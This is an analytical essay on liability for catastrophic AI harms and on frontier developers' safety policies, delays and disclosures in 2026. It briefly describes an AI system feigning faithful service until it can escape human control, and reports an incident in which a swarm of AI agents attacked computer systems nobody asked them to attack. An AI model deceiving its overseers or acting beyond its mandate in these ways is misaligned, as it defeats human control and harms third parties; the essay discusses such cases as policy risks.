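Congress faced the same problem in the 1950s, when private companies would not build reactors without protection from ruinous claims. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, the owner of a large reactor must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the large reactors contribute up to about $160 million per reactor. This makes roughly $16 billion available, and the owners owe nothing beyond that unless Congress changes the law.

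The American fund gives victims money that a single bankrupt utility could not, but the cap leaves a great deal uncovered. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at about $190 billion, nearly 12 times the size of the fund. Critics regard the cap as a subsidy because reactor owners do not pay for the most serious part of the risk.

Few people have worked out what a similar bargain for AI would look like. Tian's *Selected Essays* suggests compulsory private insurance, an industry pool, and a cap on liability set by how much the world's reinsurers could pay. Companies would qualify for the cap only if they first met safety requirements, such as outside evaluations. Preventing disasters larger than the cap would depend largely on these requirements, because the threat of paying damages would not deter companies from risking harm beyond it.

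*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that AI companies pay one another's unpaid damages. For scale, it cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina cost $125 billion and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Suppose a company worth $800 billion and its four rivals could together pay $3 trillion, and that a $20 billion precaution would halve the company's 2 percent risk of causing a disaster at least that costly. The precaution would reduce expected payments by $30 billion across the industry, but only $8 billion of that would go to the company, so it would not pay for the precaution alone. If the rivals contributed $15 billion, the company would pay only $5 billion and all five would gain.

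Friedman expects the companies to agree on audits and safety practices, with an exemption from competition law if necessary, though rivals may be reluctant to open their systems to one another.

He also considers the danger that a company will take less care if others pay for its mistakes. His simplest answer is to make the others pay only after the company at fault has run out of money, so that it risks as much as it does now. He hesitates over this because the bankrupt company might have been close to an important safety discovery, or might fall into less careful hands. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, judged partly by its computing power and AI revenue. These are poor measures of care, and a cautious large developer could pay more than a reckless small one.

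The scheme also depends on ordinary liability law, as Friedman acknowledges. If courts rarely find AI companies liable, there is little liability to share.

### Punishing the near misses

Even a fully funded pool is useless if nobody survives to claim from it. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes collecting the money earlier through punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that could have been catastrophic, the company would also pay for the larger risk it had taken.

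Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $5 billion, of which an $800 billion company bears $0.8 billion. Suppose there is also a 10 percent chance of a near miss that costs someone $10 million. To make the company bear the missing $4.2 billion on average, a court would have to award

$4.2 billion ÷ 10% = $42 billion

for that near miss. The company could pay this sum, which is the great merit of the idea.

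The award would also be 4,200 times the victim's loss. In 2003 the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should seldom exceed nine times the compensation, or $90 million in this case. Courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. A jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. An estimate of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 would reduce the award to $4.2 billion.

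A company that feared a $42 billion award might work hard to prevent near misses and do little to prevent the catastrophe. A court could reduce this problem by awarding large sums only when the precautions that would have prevented the near miss would also have made the catastrophe less likely.

A catastrophe may come without an earlier near miss for courts to punish. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes an AI system that does only limited harm when it reveals that it is pursuing goals its makers did not intend. A system that understood its situation better might appear to serve its users faithfully until it could escape human control. Courts might therefore have the fewest opportunities to punish the makers of the most dangerous systems.

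Companies could also conceal near misses, and heavier penalties would give them more reason to. Shapira and Zingales prefer remedies that reveal information, such as a law that would let people with inside knowledge sue a polluter on the government's behalf and share the proceeds. They also suggest taxing secret settlements. Such measures would make Weil's proposal for AI more practical, because a court cannot punish a company for an accident that only the company knows about.

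### Protection in exchange for certification

Some proposals would reduce AI companies' liability. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, licensed and supervised by government, certify developers that choose to take part. In return, certified developers would have some protection from lawsuits when customers misuse their models.

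Dean Ball does not think lawsuits are enough on their own. In his May 2026 essay *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, he wrote that markets and liability often deal poorly with rare catastrophes, so governments often need to regulate these risks. If a company could not pay for a disaster anyway, its liability gives the public little protection, and the public might do well to trade some of that liability for inspections beforehand. Ball has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, so he now has an interest in the outcome that he did not have when he made the proposal.

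Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, objects that the companies would pay the bodies that certify them, as banks paid the agencies that rated their securities before the financial crisis. The certifiers would also need power to demand information and withdraw certificates, so the state would be as involved as under ordinary regulation. Stout would rather control access to particular dangerous capabilities, perhaps by checking who the customers are.

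The exchange also works poorly for smaller disasters. If an accident does $10 billion of damage, an $800 billion company can pay in full, and the threat of having to pay gives it good reason to be careful. A sensible exchange would keep that threat and require certification for harms that no company could pay for.

### What is the law in 2026?

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI. Axios reports that people seeking compensation will mostly have to sue under existing laws for now, and that the spread of AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, has made the question of liability more urgent.

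Software makers have long had some protection from such suits. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that software companies disclaim responsibility in contracts that customers have little power to negotiate. But a contract binds only the people who accept it, so a disclaimer should matter less when AI injures a stranger. The stranger still has to prove who was at fault, which could be hard if a criminal misused the model. European Union rules due to apply to new products from 9 December 2026 treat software, including AI, as a product. People it injures will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

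In February 2026, Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced Senate Bill 3444, which PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes as a liability shield. Under the bill, a frontier developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety plan. The bill defined critical harms as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in property damage.

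OpenAI supported the bill. Until then, the company had mainly opposed bills that would make AI developers liable, according to a Wired report quoted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told Wired that the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

According to Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anthropic supported another bill, SB 3261, which would have required safety plans and incident reporting, and made developers liable for certain harms to children. Weil told Munis that OpenAI's position was "pretty indefensible", because companies would get almost complete protection in return for very little. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that people who engage in highly dangerous activities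 normally have to pay for the harm they cause, whatever their state of mind.

The table shows what an $800 billion company would pay for property damage it caused through carelessness, but not recklessness, if a court would otherwise have held it liable.

| Damage | Ordinary liability | Under SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $100 billion | $100 billion | Nothing |
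| $5 trillion | $800 billion | Nothing |

The firm in this example becomes judgment-proof only when damages exceed $800 billion, but the bill's shield begins at $1 billion. The bill would therefore have removed liability for harms the firm could pay for, which is where liability works best. Reactor owners also received a cap on their liability, but in return they had to buy insurance and join a pool. The bill OpenAI preferred called only for a published plan, and Munis reports that it included no means of enforcing one.

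Experts told Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass. OpenAI then joined Anthropic in supporting Senate Bill 315, according to the news digest X-Risk Daily. Senate Bill 315 requires large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow plans for dealing with catastrophic risks. It also requires yearly outside audits, which New York had dropped from its own AI law after the industry objected. Edinger's *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026) reports that the Illinois bill passed with broad support, and ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reports that the governor signed it on 6 July.

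The two bills would require very different things of a company, and OpenAI backed both within a few months. It may have changed its mind, or preferred a demanding law to a series of different laws in other states. A spokesperson told Munis in April that the company hoped state laws would inform a national framework. The audits could also make lawsuits more effective if victims' lawyers can obtain the reports, because the reports would show what a developer knew about a danger and when.

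## What have AI companies done about the dangers they foresee?

The heads of AI companies say publicly that they consider their products dangerous, and in October 2026 one of these companies told investors the same. DuPont's neighbours, by contrast, needed years of litigation to learn what the company knew about PFOA.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public. It wrote in the prospectus that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI could, without proper safeguards, "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), the company also conceded that its safeguards were incomplete and that its most capable models could meaningfully help people trying to make chemical or biological weapons.

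In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that a catastrophic accident might do more harm than "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" could cover. Anthropic was describing its own product as a possible cause of a catastrophic externality.

The cigarette makers, by contrast, denied for about forty years a harm they acknowledged in private. But a company can warn of a danger without restraining itself, and Anthropic's warning also protects Anthropic. American law requires a company that sells shares to disclose the main risks, and investors who bought after a clear warning will find it harder to argue that the company deceived them.

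In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the prospectus plays down the danger. He points out that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, and writes that concerns "have been raised" without saying whether it shares them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been clearer. He puts the risk at at least 10 percent, and even 10 percent is high enough to count as foresight for a harm on this scale.

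Mowshowitz also finds that Anthropic's business plan centers on recursive self-improvement, or using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Amodei has named the same process as one of his two main reasons for wanting the industry to slow down.

The company is less open about how far this process has gone. In October 2026 METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic provided extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, though the secrecy also protects its commercial position. Unlike DuPont, which hid the existence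 of a danger, Anthropic has admitted the danger but withheld much of the evidence about how close it is.

### How the promise to pause became conditional

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for dangerous models. If a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to have stricter safeguards in place. If the safeguards were not ready, it would pause. The policy made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly ahead, but otherwise the promise did not depend on what rivals did.

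Anthropic has since revised the policy eight times. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records both looser and stricter rules.

| Revision | What Anthropic relaxed | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests at least every six months of model improvements, instead of every three | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | A threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
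| May 2025 | Security rules no longer cover sophisticated insiders | No new safeguard |
| February 2026 | No more general promise to reach acceptable safety alone | Regular public reports on risk |
| July 2026 | Fully unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees, not all staff with ordinary clearance | A duty to disclose redactions |

Some of the looser rules have a sensible explanation. Anthropic found, for example, that testing every three months left its staff too little time to improve the tests. The change of May 2025 looks worse, because the company narrowed its security standard in the same month it first had to apply it. Anthropic argues that the danger at that level came mainly from large numbers of people using unguarded models, not from the few employees who might be able to steal one.

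The October 2024 version also said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) went much further. It separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of those recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers could no longer do useful safety research.

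This is a familiar argument from models of races. But Anthropic also wrote that the situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up its general promise before it had tried to keep it, because it expected that doing so would come to require too great a sacrifice.

In the announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for acting then:

- Its tests had become ambiguous. Models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory trials finished after stronger models had come out.
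- Governments had moved slowly, and the political mood had turned against regulation.
- No company could meet the strictest standards alone. The research organisation RAND had described one level of protection against theft by the most capable states as "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have kept the promise in name by defining the higher standards so loosely that it would always meet them. It said it rejected this because it would violate the spirit of the policy. Admitting the retreat was more honest and lets outsiders see what changed. The retreat is still a large step from unilateral toward conditional restraint.

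The policy led Anthropic to build classifiers to meet its own standard for biological weapons. These programs check a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous content. The company switched on the full set of safeguards in May 2025 and found the cost reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of Anthropic's, and laws in California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish such policies.

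By April 2025, those two rivals had also reserved the right to do less than they had promised if other companies did not take similar precautions. In the February 2025 edition of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk had really changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

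### When would Anthropic still hold back?

Anthropic's latest policy contains three commitments that depend on rivals. Two could require the company to delay a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could automate Anthropic's research or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
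| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | To match or exceed those measures, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

If Anthropic and two rivals are within two months of one another, and one rival is careless, neither of Anthropic's promises requires it to delay. It has no clear lead, and the careless rival means that not all its competitors have strong safety measures for it to match. Amodei says that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so this situation is close to normal for the industry.

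The policy also says Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it does not commit the company to doing so.

Anthropic may also justify a release by arguing that its model adds little to a danger other companies have already created. If every company makes this argument, it can leave most of the risk with no company accountable for it. Suppose five companies have similar systems and the total risk of disaster is 10 percent. If any one withdrew, the risk would fall only to 9.5 percent. Each can truthfully report that it adds half a percentage point, but the five reports together account for only 2.5 of the 10 points.

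Anthropic has put some conditions on its use of this argument. If it relies heavily on the argument, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must approve the decision. It must also publish how its safeguards compare with its rivals' and what it has done to encourage regulation. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to use the argument quietly, but they do not forbid it.

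### Crossing the threshold

The policy faced its first serious test within nine months. One of its thresholds concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, which Anthropic defines as doubling the normal rate of progress. If more computing power and better methods each triple a model's effective scale in a normal year, the scale grows ninefold. A company that achieved two years' growth in one year, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), would have doubled the rate.

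On 10 November 2026 Anthropic amended its prospectus to say that it had met this threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that a day earlier the company had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it called that assessment uncertain. The statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the company's research.

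Five days before the amendment, the outside evaluator METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

When a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report, and its promises about rivals begin to apply, but it does not have to stop. Under the policy in force until February, it needed the required safeguards before it could train or deploy a model that crossed a similar threshold, unless it used the exception for careless rivals. The definitions have changed several times, so we can't be sure that the old threshold would have covered the same development. But Anthropic's leaders now decide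 at this point whether to hold back, instead of following a rule they had already agreed to.

### Calls for everyone to slow down

More than 1,100 employees of the main AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026. They argued that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They asked for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown.

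The signatories included senior staff. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists Amodei and several of his co-founders, along with OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain. Anthropic endorsed the letter as a company.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet, potentially doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

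His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. The other steps are conditional, and Amodei openly explained why, writing that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The first step requires little sacrifice by comparison, but it could matter a great deal, because an evaluator inside the company would learn of a broken promise long before a new product revealed it.

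In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) asked the US Congress for a law requiring risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside companies. The law would also set a speed limit on AI that improves AI and create a way to pace the industry as a whole. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes him as wanting the government to block models that reach certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Anthropic imposed much the same rule on itself in 2023 and now wants a law to impose it on everyone.

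He still opposed a general pause because he thought that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the technology would bring great benefits, and that companies could build it safely.

### Is this regulatory capture?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that a leading company was asking for rules that would keep out its competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, because DuPont supported a treaty on CFCs partly because it would bind European manufacturers.

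Robert O'Callahan, a programmer who signed the July letter, rejects the accusation in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). He wrote that he signed because he agreed with the letter, and that every signatory he knew was sincere. He suspects that people look for hidden motives partly because the alternative is frightening. His account is useful evidence about the employees he knows, but a company can gain from a rule that its staff support for unselfish reasons.

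The proposal's content is better evidence than anyone's motives. A company that wanted a law to protect itself would probably ask Congress to override stricter state laws and limit lawsuits. Amodei asked for neither. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability".

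Some of the requirements would still suit a big company. Anthropic already has evaluators on its premises, and outside audits would burden a small competitor more. But a limit on the pace of progress would mostly restrict the leading companies, including Anthropic. The accusation therefore explains only parts of the plan well.

Mowshowitz instead criticizes Amodei's defense of Anthropic's position at the front as part of a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its good practices. Amodei says he asks recruits who were attracted by a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies soon become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz accepts that this works, but replies that Anthropic's example also encourages its rivals to race toward superintelligence. If the industry's best safety practices are still inadequate, as he believes, copying them does not make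 up for the extra speed. Settling this disagreement requires knowing how much danger the practices remove, not just how many companies have copied them.

### What have the companies given up?

The table applies the test of restraint to five decisions from 2026. In each case, the company had publicly identified a danger or knew of one from its own tests.

| Decision | What it cost | Did anyone compel it? | Did the danger fall? |
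|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits access to Claude Mythos Preview | Sales to everyone else, of unknown value | No | Probably, for some months |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | Federal business and a long court fight | No, the government punished it | Unclear |
| Moonshot removes hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro | Nearly 10 points on a hacking test | No known rule did | Somewhat |
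| Anthropic and OpenAI withhold code-breaking methods | Scientific credit, but no known sales | No | For now |
| Anthropic delays its next model | At least six weeks | No | Depends on how it uses the time |

Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding flaws in software, which helps both defenders and attackers. In another essay, Amodei wrote that it had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". Anthropic gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could find their own weaknesses before attackers did. In June 2026 it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power and water, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without similar safeguards. The restriction therefore gave defenders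 only a head start, but later attackers cannot exploit the flaws repaired in that time.

Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose may have been the most expensive of the five. The company objected because those purposes could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that in February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a risk to national security. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September. The company warned in its prospectus that the dispute could drive away other customers. The military can buy AI elsewhere, so the refusal may have done more to change which company supplies AI for these uses than to prevent them.

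Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the removal undid about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot also made the model's weights public in November, so a determined attacker could restore some of the missing knowledge by training the model further.

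On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said that they had told the US government first and would not publish their methods. Neither company had a product to withdraw, so caution required little sacrifice. Two companies found such weaknesses separately, so a third may well do the same, but secrecy allows time to replace the vulnerable systems. Both companies have brought forward their own replacement to the first half of 2027.

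As in older industries, a developer that quietly abandoned a dangerous project would be missing from such a list.

### How costly was the six-week delay?

In his November essay, Amodei also disclosed the clearest case so far of a frontier developer slowing its own work. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it acts as its makers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

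This counts as unilateral restraint because no law required it and Anthropic did not wait for its rivals to agree. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, it would be giving up about half of it.

The financial cost of the delay was probably modest. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. Anthropic keeps selling its existing models during the delay, so it loses only the extra sales the new model would have brought. If those came to 10 percent of revenue, six weeks of delay would cost about $0.8 billion. The 10 percent is a guess, but even three times that loss would be small for a company with $131 billion on hand.

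The shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the news, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The price had moved a lot since the company went public eleven days earlier, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors saw the delay. Still, it doesn't support the idea that shareholders always punish caution.

Outsiders also can't tell how much work the delay stopped. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the time on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another answered that an employee would probably expose the delay if it were a sham. A third claimed that OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time to safety problems in the autumn. If so, the delay put Anthropic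 at less of a disadvantage than it seems. The evaluators inside Anthropic could help settle these doubts if the company lets them publish their findings.

*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers against misuse, which delayed some launches. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from building stronger models to alignment and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior people. Skilled researchers are scarce, so this may prove a larger sacrifice than the six weeks. Some of the work also benefits Anthropic directly, since a stolen model would be a commercial disaster.

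Constantin also reports a 14-day wait before Anthropic can use a new frontier model in research on better ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The effect depends on how much the new model would have sped up research. Suppose staff carry on with the old model during a wait of W days, and the new one would have made them s times as fast. The wait then delays their work by

W × (1 − 1/s)

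| How much faster the new model makes research | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20% faster (s = 1.2) | 2 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast (s = 2) | 7 days | 45 days |
| Five times as fast (s = 5) | 11 days | 72 days |

A 14-day wait loses almost nothing while the help from new models is modest, and it never delays a model by more than 14 days. It tests the idea of waiting more than it slows development, and Amodei described it as an experiment that might be lengthened. Its main use may be to give staff two weeks to examine a model before it starts to influence its successors.

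Competitors did not visibly follow. Constantin reports that the day before the essay appeared, Google DeepMind had attributed the latest leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement.

### Shorter tests and late reports

Other decisions suggest less restraint. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to check some new models for dangers, after allowing months for earlier ones. One person who tested GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months. People familiar with the work blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Automated tests can do in hours what used to take people weeks, but they find only what their designers thought to look for, and testers discover some dangerous abilities only after long experimentation.

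Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a safety report on the model about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental. But calling a model experimental does not reduce the harm it can do, and a report published after a release cannot help anyone judge beforehand whether the release is wise.

These lapses saved the companies a few weeks at most, and no known disaster followed. They still matter, because a company's promise to accept a much longer delay is harder to believe if it will not wait three weeks to publish a report.

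AI companies have also kept some of their promises. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building a system that could find ways around its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it paid to try. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives a deadline of January 2027 and a completion date of 6 October 2026. Anthropic graded its own work, and the goal did not require it to slow down. The example suggests that the company reliably carries out safety measures that take money and effort, but it does not show whether the company would carry out measures that made it lose to competitors.

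### Has any company stopped?

By early December 2026, no frontier developer had publicly abandoned training a stronger model for safety reasons alone. Anthropic has come closest, but it has postponed only one stage of the work and intends to begin that stage in January. Amodei says that if Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop".

That belief would have to form among people who have spent years building the technology. Some of them have left, including an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September, warning that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). A colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10 percent.

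Anthropic's owners could not easily prevent its leaders from stopping. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must by law balance its shareholders' profits against the interests of the people it affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. Its seven founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters through a special share, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose most of the board. A hedge fund could not press the company to drop a costly promise the way Elliott Management pressed BP. But the same arrangement also prevents outsiders from making it stop, and Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

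Stopping would also be far more expensive than a six-week delay. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power. That is about six times its cash on hand and nearly twelve years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Unless Anthropic can cancel or resell much of that capacity, it must grow rapidly to pay for it, and that growth depends on selling ever more capable models.
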